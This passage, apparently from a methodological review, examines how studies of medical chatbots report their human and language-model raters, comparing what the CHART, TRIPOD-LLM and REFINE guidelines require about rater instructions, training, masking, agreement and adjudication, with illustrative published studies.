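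The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that the study does not test. If that is impossible, researchers can have a second, unrelated judge score all the answers and report both sets of results. As with human raters, removing model names from the answers does not hide a familiar style.

### The case for and against model judges

The clearest advantage of using language models as raters is their lower cost. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians about $9.17 per answer evaluated, while Claude, the most expensive model rater, cost about $0.12. At those prices, scoring 5,000 answers would cost about $46,000 with clinicians and $600 with Claude. Researchers can therefore score every answer instead of a sample, and repeat the evaluation whenever a company updates its chatbot.

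A model judge is also easier to document than a physician rater. Its prompt can contain every instruction it received, whereas physicians may have heard explanations in a meeting that nobody recorded. Another team can run the published prompt on the same answers and compare the results, as long as the provider still offers that version of the model.

The main objection to model judges is that they can miss the errors that matter most. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician who audited 60 items of training data found six factual errors and four unsafe recommendations. Two model judges checked the same items, and each flagged three of the six errors and two of the four unsafe recommendations. The judges also scored the items on a broader rubric. One gave low scores to nine of the ten items the clinician rejected, but also to 17 of the 50 the clinician accepted. For the other judge, the counts were eight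 and 11. These are small numbers from one clinician, but they support using a judge to find answers worth checking more than to certify answers as safe.

How useful a model judge is also depends on the task. The evidence for using one is fairly good for checking short answers against a reference answer and for scoring narrow, physician-written items. It is much weaker for broad 1-to-5 ratings of qualities such as demographic bias, where a clinician's knowledge of local patients matters and may not be in the prompt.

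### Human scores as the yardstick

Checking a language model judge against human raters is only as informative as the human scores. Suppose physicians rate 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate without a definition of accuracy. Twenty of the answers contain only true statements but, like the warfarin reply, omit a dangerous drug interaction, and the physicians rate all 20 as accurate. If researchers then adjust the judge's prompt until its verdicts match all of the physicians', the judge will also rate those 20 answers as accurate.

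Agreement is now 100%, and the judge will accept similar omissions in every later study that uses it. If the physicians had counted omissions as inaccuracies, the same judge would have matched them on only 80 answers. Publishing the prompt may not reveal the problem, because the prompt too may mention only "accuracy".

Disagreement among physicians also limits how closely a judge can match them. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 22.5% of cases. If exactly two physicians had scored every case, even the best possible judge could match only about 89% of their individual verdicts, since it can match only one of them when they disagree.

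Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the variation depended on the individual case in ways that neither the benchmark's labels nor the physicians' apparent specialties explained.

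Discussion between raters can hide their disagreement. The Rwandan clinicians discussed their larger differences before the scores became final, and Williams and colleagues kept no record of what changed. The model judges were therefore compared with a consensus, and readers can't see the scores the clinicians started from. The judges' prompt may also lack any rules the clinicians agreed on during discussion. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may sometimes differ from clinicians because the judge is right. Agreement figures alone can't identify these cases, but a guideline-based reference standard could settle some of them.

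*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes its human comparison more fully. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics scored 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts or those of the language model judge. According to the paper's methods, the judge could pass if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second criterion is too lenient, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval and makes passing easier. All 159 answers also came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check cannot show whether the judge scores other models' answers equally well. Readers can identify both weaknesses only because the paper discloses these details.

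## What medical reporting guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines cover most studies in which people score a medical language model's answers. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies of language models in healthcare more generally, so an evaluation of a chatbot's answers to patients falls under both. CHART requires authors to state whether the raters knew which chatbot they were assessing. TRIPOD-LLM requires them to describe the raters' instructions and report how closely the raters agreed. Neither checklist mentions rater training.

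### How experts write a guideline

According to *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the team that developed CHART began by drawing 120 candidate checklist items from the review by Huo and colleagues.

The team then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants vote on each item, see the results and comments, and vote again. Of the 1,043 people invited, including clinicians, journal editors, AI researchers and patients, 531 completed both rounds. Participants could choose "include", "maybe include", "uncertain", "maybe exclude" or "exclude". An item reached consensus if at least 80% chose either of the two "include" options or at least 80% chose either of the two "exclude" options.

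An item could reach that consensus threshold even if fewer than a third of voters were sure of it, for example if 30% chose "include" and 50% chose "maybe include". But the survey results were only advisory, and a panel of 48 experts, including four patients, made the final decisions. They saw the raw votes, discussed the items for 12 hours over three online meetings, and could reword items or add new ones. They discussed each contested item until they agreed, so they never needed a formal vote. As when raters settle their scores by discussion, the final list doesn't show how much the panel members disagreed at first.

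In the final step, pilot testing, groups of five researchers who had published chatbot studies applied the draft checklist to ten papers by other people. None of them flagged an item as inappropriate, and after two rounds they had no new comments, so the team made only small changes to wording, order and layout. The pilot is good evidence that researchers in the field can use the checklist, but it did not test whether a paper that satisfies every item gives readers enough information to judge the scores.

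The finished checklist has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* appeared in six journals at once.

### What CHART requires about the scoring

These are the subitems that bear most directly on how people scored the answers:

| Subitem | What authors have to report |
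|---|---|
| 7a | The reference standard that defines a successful answer |
| 7b | The process they used to evaluate the chatbot's performance |
| 7bi | How many team members did the evaluating, and their characteristics |
| 7bii | Any part that patients or the public played in it |
| 7biii | Whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing |
| 8 | How they arrived at the sample size |
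| 9a | The statistical methods, including any check on whether the chatbot gives reproducible answers |
| 9ai | The measures of performance |
| 10c | The results of any assessment for harmful, biased or misleading answers |

The invented study with a mean accuracy of 4.2 could cover all of these in a few lines:

> Three general practitioners, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 100 answers for accuracy on a five-point scale against the national guideline. They did not know which chatbot had written each answer. No patients took part. We chose 100 answers for convenience and did not repeat any question. The mean rating was 4.2, and the raters reported no harmful answers.

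This passage is clearly better than the original sentence because a reader now knows who the raters were, what they checked the answers against and that they did not know where the answers came from. It still leaves out what separated a 3 from a 4, whether omissions counted, whether the raters had practised and how closely they agreed.

Whether the passage satisfies CHART depends on how strictly an editor reads "the process" of evaluation in subitem 7b. The phrase could include the rating form, the instructions, any practice rounds and the rule for settling disagreements. An editor could require all of these or accept the passage as it stands.

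CHART is much more specific about what researchers typed into the chatbot. Authors have to provide the prompts in full, explain how they developed them, give their sources, describe the people who wrote them, and state whether each prompt went into a separate chat. No subitem requires them to provide the text that the raters worked from. CHART's separate checklist for abstracts includes the number and characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, but not those of the people who scored the answers.

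The emphasis on prompts is reasonable, given the gaps the review found and the effect a prompt can have on the answer. But the score for the same answer can also change with the instructions given to raters, as the warfarin reply shows.

Subitem 8 is similarly limited because it covers only the sample of answers. Authors must explain why they collected 100 answers but not why they used three raters. In the earlier calculation for this invented study, however, differences between raters accounted for most of the uncertainty in the mean.

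### What the BMJ explanation adds

*Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (The CHART Collaborative, 2025), a companion paper in the BMJ, gives a rationale and an invented extract for the subitems. It offers more help with criteria than the checklist does, but little more on instructions and nothing on rater training.

On subitem 7b, the paper advises authors to explain how they classify unclear answers, such as when a chatbot calls cancer screening "reasonable" without recommending it, or lists several options without choosing one. Authors should preferably decide beforehand how to treat such cases and record the decision in a protocol. This comes close to requiring a rule for mixed answers, but the advice is mainly about sorting answers into correct and incorrect. The paper also suggests graded scales for measuring how far an answer departs from the reference standard,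 but it does not advise authors to describe what the points on those scales mean.

The paper ranks evidence-based clinical guidelines as the most important reference standard, but it also accepts textbooks, websites and the investigators themselves. A team that used its own opinion as the standard can therefore satisfy subitem 7a by saying so.

According to the explanation of subitem 7bi, expert raters may mark answers by their own practice where it differs from the guideline a paper names as the standard. This can happen even with raters who seem ideal, such as two surgeons who specialise in the disease the answers are about. Readers can look out for this only if they know the raters' specialty.

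The BMJ paper is stricter than the checklist about harmful answers. Authors should describe how they looked for harm in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and to the same standard as the rest of the evaluation. Taken literally, this would require the raters' full instructions for both the harm assessment and the rest of the evaluation, since nobody can repeat the scoring without them. The paper also mentions a World Health Organization scale with five degrees of harm, from none to death.

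### Where agreement appears

Measures of agreement come up twice in the BMJ paper, but neither passage requires authors to report how closely the raters agreed.

The explanation of subitem 9ai gives Cohen's kappa as a possible measure of performance, where it describes how well the chatbot's answers match the reference standard. A study could report a kappa of 0.80 between a chatbot and a guideline without comparing one rater with another. Readers of a paper that follows CHART should therefore check which two sets of judgements any reported kappa compares.

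In the second passage, on masking, the paper suggests two ways studies might show that masking worked and that raters were fair. One is to measure how well the raters' judgements match. This is weak evidence about masking, because raters who all recognise the source can still agree, as they did in the mouth cancer study. The other is to plant deliberately better and worse answers and see how raters score them. This is a good test of whether raters notice quality, but they could pass it while knowing who wrote each answer. Asking raters to guess the source tests masking more directly.

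### An invented example with a contradiction

The extracts in the BMJ paper describe an imaginary study of ChatGPT's advice on appendicitis. A surgical resident and a patient evaluate 60 answers, and a senior surgeon helps settle disagreements. Any incorrect information makes an answer count as incorrect, which is a clear rule for partly correct answers. The extracts do not give the number of disagreements or mention any practice by the raters, and no subitem requires them to.

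Two of the extracts also contradict each other. Under subitem 10b, two outside surgeons conclude that an incorrect chatbot answer could have caused considerable harm by delaying surgery. Under subitem 10c, the imaginary authors report finding no answers that might harm a patient. Both subitems have an entry, so a check for completeness would not reveal the contradiction. A stated definition of harm might have revealed it, because the authors would have had to apply that definition to the answer about delayed surgery.

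According to the paper, its extracts illustrate the checklist and should not be taken as models of good methods. Still, busy authors are likely to imitate them, and including the raters' instructions and a figure for their agreement would have taken only two sentences.

### TRIPOD-LLM

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, extend TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for clinical prediction models, to studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model for healthcare. The checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain types of study. Authors select their research design and the model's task on a website, which then lists the items they need. The subitems on raters apply to every design and task:

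- **7d** applies when somebody has to use judgement to assess an outcome. Authors should describe the assessors' qualifications, any instructions they received, relevant demographic information and how far they agreed.
- **8a** applies to annotation. Authors should report how people labelled the text and provide the annotation guidelines, with examples.
- **8b** requires the number of annotators, the share of the data that more than one of them labelled, and their agreement.
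- **8c** requires the annotators' background and experience, or the characteristics of any models that did the labelling.

How much this adds for a scoring study depends on what counts as annotation, which the guideline's glossary does not define. In language research, the word often refers to labeling text to create a dataset, such as marking which hospital notes mention a diagnosis. A physician who gives a chatbot's answer a 4 is also labeling text, so 8a to 8c could apply. But an author could reasonably treat the scores as an outcome and apply only 7d.

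The difference is considerable. To satisfy 7d, the invented study would need to add little more than this:

> The raters, two women and one man, received one page of written instructions. The intraclass correlation was 0.50.

A reader would learn that instructions existed but not whether omissions counted as errors. It would also be unclear whether 0.50 describes one rater or the average of three, which 7d does not require authors to specify. GRRAS, the guideline for agreement studies, requires more detail about such statistics. If 8a applies too, the authors have to provide the page of instructions itself, with examples. That page would probably contain the definition of accuracy and the anchors, so following 8a could resolve several of a reader's questions.

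Gallifant and colleagues give some support to the broader reading. They discuss instructing assessors and having two people label data together as quality control for both building datasets and evaluating models. They also refer to a "requirement for dual annotation", but 8b contains no such requirement. A study in which one person labelled everything can comply by reporting that 0% of the data had a second annotator. Gallifant and colleagues state elsewhere that the guideline does not prescribe how to evaluate a model.

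TRIPOD-LLM also covers model judges better than CHART does. Besides 8c, subitem 7b requires evaluation studies to report, where applicable, how an automated measure correlates with human evaluation of the text. A model judge's score is an automated measure, so this should prompt authors to compare the judge's scores with human ratings. CHART has only a space for the number of "automated" evaluators in the flow diagram that accompanies the checklist. The diagram has no line for the judge's version or prompt, or for the number of clinicians.

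The clearest omission from TRIPOD-LLM is masking (hiding information from the people who assess outcomes), which TRIPOD+AI includes as an item. Subitem 7e of TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to specify how they compared the model with other models or with people. Some may mention masking there, but the wording doesn't suggest it. The checklist also omits rater training and the procedure for settling disagreements between raters.

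### A smaller process with more specific items

TRIPOD-LLM came from a much smaller and faster process than CHART did. Of the 56 people invited to its Delphi survey, 26 completed it, and Gallifant and colleagues describe only one round. The panel held the first of its two meetings the day before the survey closed. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may have limited the consensus and the range of views behind it.

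CHART had the stronger process by the usual criteria, but TRIPOD-LLM has more specific requirements about instructions and agreement. One likely reason is that 20 of its 26 respondents worked mainly in AI, machine learning, clinical informatics or language processing, where written annotation guidelines and measures of agreement are familiar, even if many papers omit them. Its developers could also build on TRIPOD+AI, which already had an item on the qualifications and demographics of people who assess outcomes by judgement. A large vote shows how widely experts support the items on a list, but the list may still omit information readers need.

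### Which studies each guideline covers

CHART applies to studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and evaluate its replies. The lumbar-fusion study by Kara and Işık is a typical case. CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time, although its developers plan extensions for other designs. Until those appear, the developers recommend using CHART alongside the guideline for the study's design, such as CONSORT for a trial.

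TRIPOD-LLM covers a broader range of tasks than CHART, including long answers to questions, conversation, summaries, translation and the writing of medical documents. It would therefore apply to the emergency medicine study in which physicians scored handoff notes written by a model. CHART does not obviously apply to that study, because the model gave no health advice.

Gallifant and colleagues explicitly extended TRIPOD-LLM beyond the prediction models covered by the older TRIPOD guidelines. However, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for diagnostic and prognostic prediction models. An author who relied on this description could conclude that TRIPOD-LLM doesn't apply to a chatbot study, and so skip its items on instructions and agreement.

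### REFINE and the narrower guidelines

REFINE, a checklist published in February 2026, covers language models and foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) in medical research, including models that read scans. Fifty-four experts voted in both rounds, and an item needed 75% support to stay on the checklist. About two-thirds of the contributors came from radiology-related AI. Mese and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have missed the needs of other specialties, and that nobody outside the group tested the checklist before its release.

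The checklist has 44 items, and authors answer each with "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable". "Partial" is useful for information about raters, since authors who report the number of raters but not their specialty could otherwise answer "yes".

Item 5.2 covers "human evaluator characteristics and reliability analysis", which includes both who the raters were and how well they agreed. Item 5.1 covers the evaluation method, and its instructions require authors to specify whether they used human review, performance statistics, text similarity or a model judge. Under item 4.7, authors report how many people established the reference standard, their qualifications and how they resolved disagreements. Neither the CHART nor the TRIPOD-LLM checklist includes how disagreements were resolved. But item 4.7 concerns the people who created the correct answers, so an author may decide that it does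 not apply if clinicians' scores are the study's result and not its reference standard.

REFINE item 3.3 also requires authors to explain how they selected the outputs they evaluated. If a researcher generated five replies to each question and gave raters only the best one, the mean rating would reflect the researcher's selection as well as the chatbot's performance.

Three other guidelines have narrower purposes, as Mese and colleagues describe them:

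- **DEAL** has one pathway for studies that develop advanced models and another for studies that use existing ones.
- **MI-CLEAR-LLM** sets minimum requirements for reports of a model's accuracy in healthcare. It concentrates on prompts, how researchers accessed the model, and how they dealt with random variation in its output.
- **STARD-AI**, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers matters such as the selection of participants, the reference standard and measures of performance. It gives limited coverage to features of generative models such as prompts.

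MI-CLEAR-LLM suits studies that can count a model's answers as right or wrong. STARD-AI suits studies of systems that detect a disease, where results can be checked against a biopsy or a later diagnosis. Neither guideline's focus fits a study in which three physicians rate the empathy of a paragraph.

A study by Bilgin and colleagues gives some idea of how DEAL works in practice. They compared two language models with five human reviewers at checking whether rheumatology papers followed STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational research. They followed DEAL's pathway for existing models and also drew on GRRAS. They reported thoroughly on the models, giving the versions, subscription level, settings and date, and described a three-step prompt that included two example articles with an outside evaluator's scores. The full prompts are in a supplement.

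The methods section gives much less detail about the human reviewers. It reports their seniority and that they worked independently with the STROBE checklist and the same three answer options as the models, but it mentions no examples or practice. If the reviewers had none, the models received help that the reviewers did not, which could explain some of the differences between them. Otherwise, the paper omits information that readers need to interpret the comparison.

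### The guidelines side by side

In the table below, "named" means an item mentions the detail. "General" means no item mentions it, but an item on the evaluation process, the instructions or the measures is broad enough to include it. "Absent" means no item mentions or includes it. The REFINE column is based on the titles of REFINE's 44 items, not the longer instructions under them.

| Detail | CHART checklist | CHART explanation in the BMJ | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE item titles |
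|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater identity | Named (7bi) | Named | Named (7d, 8c) | Named (5.2) |
| Masking | Named (7biii) | Named | Absent | General (5.1) |
| Instructions | General (7b) | General | Named (7d, 8a) | General (5.1) |
| Training | General (7b) | General | Absent | General (5.1) |
| Scored examples | General (7b) | General | Named for annotation, though not as scored (8a) | General (5.1) |
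| Criterion definitions | General (7a, 7b) | Named in part, as rules for classifying answers | General (7c, 8a) | General (5.1) |
| Anchors | General (7b) | General | General (7d, 8a) | General (5.1) |
| Agreement between raters | General (9a) | Optional, as a check on masking | Named (7d, 8b) | Named (5.2) |
| Adjudication | General (7b) | Only in an invented example | Absent | General (5.1) |
| Model judges | Only in the flow diagram | Mentioned, but with no details required | Named (8c) | General (5.1) |

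Existing guidelines already cover several of the details missing from published studies. An author who completed both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM would have to disclose who the raters were, whether they knew the source of what they rated, what instructions they had and how closely they agreed. A journal that requires only CHART could get most of this benefit by also requiring subitem 7d from TRIPOD-LLM.

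Training and adjudication are the clearest gaps. No item in the three checklists mentions either one for people who score a model's answers. The REFINE instructions on disagreements apply to the reference standard, and the senior surgeon in the BMJ paper appears only in an example. An author could follow all three checklists without disclosing that the raters had practised until they agreed, or that a third physician had decided a fifth of the scores.

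Criterion definitions and anchors are better covered, but only if authors publish the raters' full instructions. Under TRIPOD-LLM, whether they do so depends on whether they regard scoring as annotation. Adding a line to item 7d that requires the raters' full instructions would remove this ambiguity.

A "general" entry in the table is weaker than it looks. Unlike TRIPOD-LLM, CHART has no "absent" entries for training or adjudication, but this is because its item 7b is so broad. A careful author might respond to such an item by describing everything, including steps that no checklist developer thought of, but "two physicians reviewed the responses" could also satisfy it. A specific list like the one in 7d makes the listed details hard to overlook, but authors may assume the list is complete and omit anything not on it.

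Broad wording fits more kinds of studies. An item on anchors, for example, doesn't apply when raters only choose the better of two answers. Every extra line also makes a checklist more tedious to complete, and CHART already has 39. Developers could keep the broad item and list the expected details in the explanation, as the BMJ paper does for unclear answers. This adds little work for authors, but it helps only those who read the explanation.

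### How the checklists can change

The developers of both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM intend to keep them up to date. CHART's steering group planned to search the literature continuously and meet every six months until the end of 2026, and to review the timetable for later updates by then. At least 90% of a standing panel of 14 people must agree to any change to a checklist item. If all 14 vote, two objections would block a new item on training. The high threshold protects authors from frequent changes to the checklist, but it also makes an early omission hard to correct.

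TRIPOD-LLM has a more open procedure. Anyone can propose a new item or clearer wording through its website or a public code repository, and an expert panel plans to meet every three months to consider the suggestions. Gallifant and colleagues expect the checklist printed in their article to go out of date, and they ask authors to cite the version they used. If a paper cites only "TRIPOD-LLM", readers can't tell which items its authors used.

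## Fuller disclosure proposals and whether checklists work

The medical checklists do not mention rater training or how researchers settle disagreements between people who score a model's answers. Researchers in language technology have written fuller lists, partly because missing details kept them from repeating one another's studies.

In 2023, Belz, Thomson and colleagues reported on an attempt to reconstruct earlier human evaluations and test whether they were reproducible. They listed the obstacles in their title, *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*, and called the task impossible in the subtitle. A companion paper, which *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) also cites, describes a "reproducibility crisis" in human evaluation.

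Other teams have continued this work. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) describes a repeat of a human evaluation of computer-written fact-check explanations. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors, and the researchers thank the original authors for their help. A team that depends on such help can repeat a study only while the original authors still have their files and answer their email. The same would apply to anyone rescoring a chatbot's medical answers under the original rules.

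### Three proposals

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form on which researchers record the details of a human evaluation. Shimorina and Belz released the first version in 2021, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of its questions. Several cover matters that a medical author could easily leave out:

- what training the raters receive, and what background they have;
- what they see while they score;
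- how free they are to choose when and how quickly they work;
- whether they can give feedback;
- what the researchers do to ensure quality;
- how the researchers process the responses.

Training has its own question here, so authors don't have to guess whether a general item covers it. The question about pace is also useful because a physician who scores 100 answers in one evening may judge the last 20 less carefully than one who spreads all 100 over two weeks.

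In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2025) revised the questions after using the form in many experiments, including reproductions, and added clearer guidance and a new tool for filling it in. They wanted different users to complete the form more consistently, since two datasheets are hard to compare if the people completing them understood the questions differently.

Mei and colleagues propose a shorter list. They want authors to report the same 20 items they looked for in published papers: four on the task, nine on how researchers organised the rating and seven on the analysis. These include raters' pay, ethics review and statistical uncertainty. But the list has no item on masking or the reference standard and no separate item on what scale points mean, so a medical author would need to use it alongside CHART.

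Mei and colleagues also suggest that authors may not need to report agreement if raters settle their differences by discussion. This seems wrong for medical studies, because the level of agreement before discussion may be the only sign that raters understood a criterion differently.

To show that the details need little space, Mei and colleagues print a model passage of about 160 words about their own study. It covers the number of papers, who the coders were, their training and their agreement, and refers readers to an appendix for the guidelines and screenshots. It omits how the team settled disagreements, which is one of the 20 items. Its agreement figures for multiple-choice questions, like the yes-or-no figures compared earlier, also conflict with those in the methods section:

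| Type of question | Methods section | Model passage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81%, kappa 0.51 | 73%, kappa 0.54 |
| Multiple choice | 53% to 69%, kappa 0.46 to 0.52 | Kappa 0.25 to 0.3 |

The gap is widest for multiple-choice questions, where the kappa in the passage is little more than half the one in the methods section. Both describe five papers and 155 questions per person, so different samples probably don't explain the gap. Either version would fully satisfy a checklist item on reporting agreement. Even researchers who care a great deal about reporting can publish conflicting figures, and a reader would need the coders' individual answers to find out which are right.

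Yang and colleagues focus on the criteria, recommending that evaluations break broad qualities into specific judgements and define each score level with a representative example answer. They also recommend that raters train and practise before the main study. This advice is about running an evaluation, but studies could apply it to reporting by publishing their example answers.

Examples can settle cases that definitions leave open. If researchers printed the invented warfarin reply beside its score of 2 and the reason for that score, raters and readers would know how the study treated omissions.

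### The example sentence in full

The invented sentence about three physicians, 100 answers and a mean accuracy of 4.2 could become the following passage. All the details are invented.

> Three general practitioners rated one chatbot's answers to 100 patient questions about pain relief. The raters, two women and one man with 11, 14 and 22 years of experience, worked at different practices. We recruited them by emailing 40 local practitioners, and our university paid them $600 each. None of them wrote the questions or this paper. They knew that a chatbot had written the answers, but not which one. "Accuracy" meant that the advice was right for the patient described, according to the 2025 national guideline or, where the guideline gave no advice, the national drug formulary. Omissions counted if they could change what the patient should do. A 5 meant no errors, a 4 meant an error that would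 not affect care, a 3 meant an error that could delay relief but not cause harm, a 2 meant mostly correct advice with a dangerous error or omission, and a 1 meant mostly incorrect advice. After a one-hour briefing, the raters practised on 20 answers from four other chatbots. All three gave the same score to eight of them. They discussed the rest, and we added a rule about outdated doses. They then scored ten new answers without discussion and agreed on six. We excluded all 30 of these answers from the results. Each rater scored all 100 study answers alone, in a different random order. We averaged the ratings and did not adjudicate disagreements. No language model did any scoring. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.50 for one rater (95% interval 0.35 to 0.63) and 0.75 for the average of three. The mean rating was 4.2, and the raters' own means were 4.5, 4.3 and 3.8. Of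 the 300 ratings, 153 were 5s, 84 were 4s, 36 were 3s, 24 were 2s and three were 1s. Fourteen answers received a 2 or lower from at least one rater, and five of them did from all three.

Unlike the original sentence, this version shows that one practitioner was much stricter than the other two. It also shows that the share of seriously flawed answers is 5% if all three raters have to give a 2 or lower, and 14% if only one has to.

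The passage also reveals weaknesses. There were only three raters, all volunteers from one area, and the practice rounds were small. The chatbot's version, the prompts and the dates would go elsewhere in the methods section, as CHART requires.

Four kinds of material belong in a supplement:

- **Instructions.** The full text the raters had, with each version, what changed between versions, and any slides or script from the briefing.
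- **The scoring form.** A copy or screenshot that shows the order of the criteria and whether raters could leave comments, skip questions or change earlier scores.
- **Practice items.** All 30 answers, the chatbot that wrote each one, every rater's score before discussion, and the reasons for any score the group agreed on.
- **Individual ratings.** A table with one row for each rater and answer, 300 rows in this case, with a code for the rater, the position of the answer in that rater's sequence, the score and any comment. Readers also need the answers themselves.

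Using codes instead of names may not fully protect three raters whose experience and sex are in the paper, because colleagues might work out which of them was strict. Researchers should therefore ask raters for permission to publish individual ratings before scoring begins, and can leave out personal details that readers don't need.

### Do checklists change what authors report?

A convincing test would compare papers from before and after a guideline appeared, in journals that adopted it and journals that did not. CHART and TRIPOD-LLM date from 2025, so there has been little time for such a comparison. Adherence studies, which measure how many checklist items papers satisfy, are easier to do, but they can't show whether authors reported an item because of the checklist.

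CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, has had much longer to take effect. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites two studies of adherence to it. One found overall adherence of 67% in 463 abstracts from five leading journals, ranging from 55% to 78% by journal. The other found adherence of 60% to 70% in heart failure trials across two decades.

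These figures show that a well-known guideline can exist for decades without producing complete reports. The guideline may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how complete the same papers would have been without it. The full checklist and the one for abstracts also contain different items, so their results are not directly comparable.

Language research conferences have introduced reproducibility checklists, but Mei and colleagues found no clear improvement in reporting between 2023 and 2025. They point out that authors fill in the checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely check the answers. This suggests that a checklist may have little effect if nobody compares it with the paper, although the study had no conferences without checklists for comparison.

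### Four chatbot studies that cite CHART

Four studies from August and September 2026 show what authors who cite CHART disclose. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated answers about mouth ulcers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covered bacterial vaginosis, a common imbalance of vaginal bacteria. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered survival and recurrence. The fourth is *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*.

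These four studies are illustrations, not a survey. All come from hospital teams in China, appeared in journals from the same publisher, have similar designs and used five raters each. Two share an author.

| Disclosure | Mouth ulcers | Bacterial vaginosis | Mpox | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the raters were | Dental clinicians, with names, ranks and 6 to 26 years of experience | Senior obstetrician-gynaecologists with 9 to 15 years of experience | Two physicians and three nurses in infectious disease | Health professionals from five stated fields |
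| Masking | None | None, with a reason | Coded names, order not randomised | Names hidden |
| Practice scoring | Answers to five prompts, total not stated | 25 answers | Done, number not stated | Done, number not stated |
| Meaning of each accuracy score | In the article | In the article | In the article, briefly | Not in the article |
| Agreement on safety (kappa) | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.893 |
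| Settling disagreements about safety | Discussion until all agreed | Discussion until all agreed | Majority vote | Majority vote |
| Individual ratings | Kept, but release not mentioned | Kept, but release not mentioned | Published for safety | Not among the nine listed supplements |

All four papers state whether the raters were masked, which CHART explicitly requires, and two report that they were not. The papers vary more on practice scoring and individual ratings, which CHART does not name. This pattern would be expected if authors report what a checklist names, but all four papers also mention training, so the checklist can't be the only influence. Without similar papers from before CHART, we can't know how much the guideline contributed.

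The details that are present make the results much easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues classified 64 of 265 lung cancer answers (24%) as unsafe, compared with 16 of 150 (11%) for Wang and colleagues' mouth ulcer answers. Part of this gap may come from how each paper defined "unsafe" rather than from chatbots being more dangerous on cancer. Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if, among other things, it did not state that AI information should not replace a clinician's advice. Wang and colleagues required a statement or omission that could plausibly cause material harm. Readers can see this difference because both papers include their definitions.

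Miao and colleagues compared the final scores with the median of the five independent ratings and found that 1,218 of 1,220 matched, so discussion barely changed the results. Few studies with consensus scoring report this comparison. Miao and colleagues also explain that they did not mask the answers because removing every recognisable feature would have meant editing the text under evaluation.

The agreement figures are harder to assess. All four kappas for safety are high compared with those in many other studies of medical answers. Detailed scoring rules and practice may explain this, but in the two unmasked studies, raters may also have shared expectations about particular chatbots. In the mouth ulcer study, single-rater reliability was between 0.852 and 0.858 for six quite different measures, from accuracy to the presence of authors and dates. These figures are surprisingly similar,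 and the individual ratings would help readers understand why.

The mpox study counted an answer as unsafe only if at least three of five raters considered it unsafe, which gave 31 unsafe answers out of 312. Because the study released every rater's safety ratings, a cautious reader can also count answers that only one or two raters considered unsafe.

### Judging whether a paper complies

Deciding whether a paper satisfies a checklist also takes judgement. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) assessed 41 trials of AI tools against the 11 items that CONSORT-AI added to CONSORT in 2020. Another team had already assessed the same trials for a published review, and agreement between the two teams had a kappa of 0.65. Luo and colleagues call this moderate, although the scale they cite classes it as substantial.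 A small difference in adherence between two groups of papers could therefore arise because different reviewers assessed them.

Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers agreed completely on explicit items, such as whether a trial gave its inclusion criteria, but only moderately on items that required more judgement, with kappas of 0.53 for allocation concealment and 0.54 for departures from the protocol. A requirement to "describe the evaluation process" is therefore likely to cause more disputes than a requirement to state how many answers the raters practised on.

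Language models could make checking take less work, but different models can give very different results. Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score 20 published trials on the 37 parts of the CONSORT checklist, giving full, half or no credit for each part.

| Model | Mean score | Trials that scored at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
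| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

A journal with a 90% pass mark would accept a quarter of these trials or none, depending on which model scored them. Weighted kappa between pairs of models was only 0.31 to 0.49. No person scored the trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

The models agreed almost completely on whether a trial's report included its background and objectives. They differed most on whether the report included the reason the trial ended or was stopped. Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring rule that gave no credit for items that did not apply to a trial. One model may have counted reaching the planned end as an explanation, while another marked the explanation as missing.

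Luo and colleagues compared six models' judgements with those of a published review and of their own team. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the review on 86.5% of judgements and the team on 81.6%. The worst matched them on 61.9% and 63.0%. The models date from early 2024 or before, so current ones may well do better. But vague items would remain a problem, because a model can match people only as closely as people agree on what counts as reported.

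### Workload, box-ticking and false assurance

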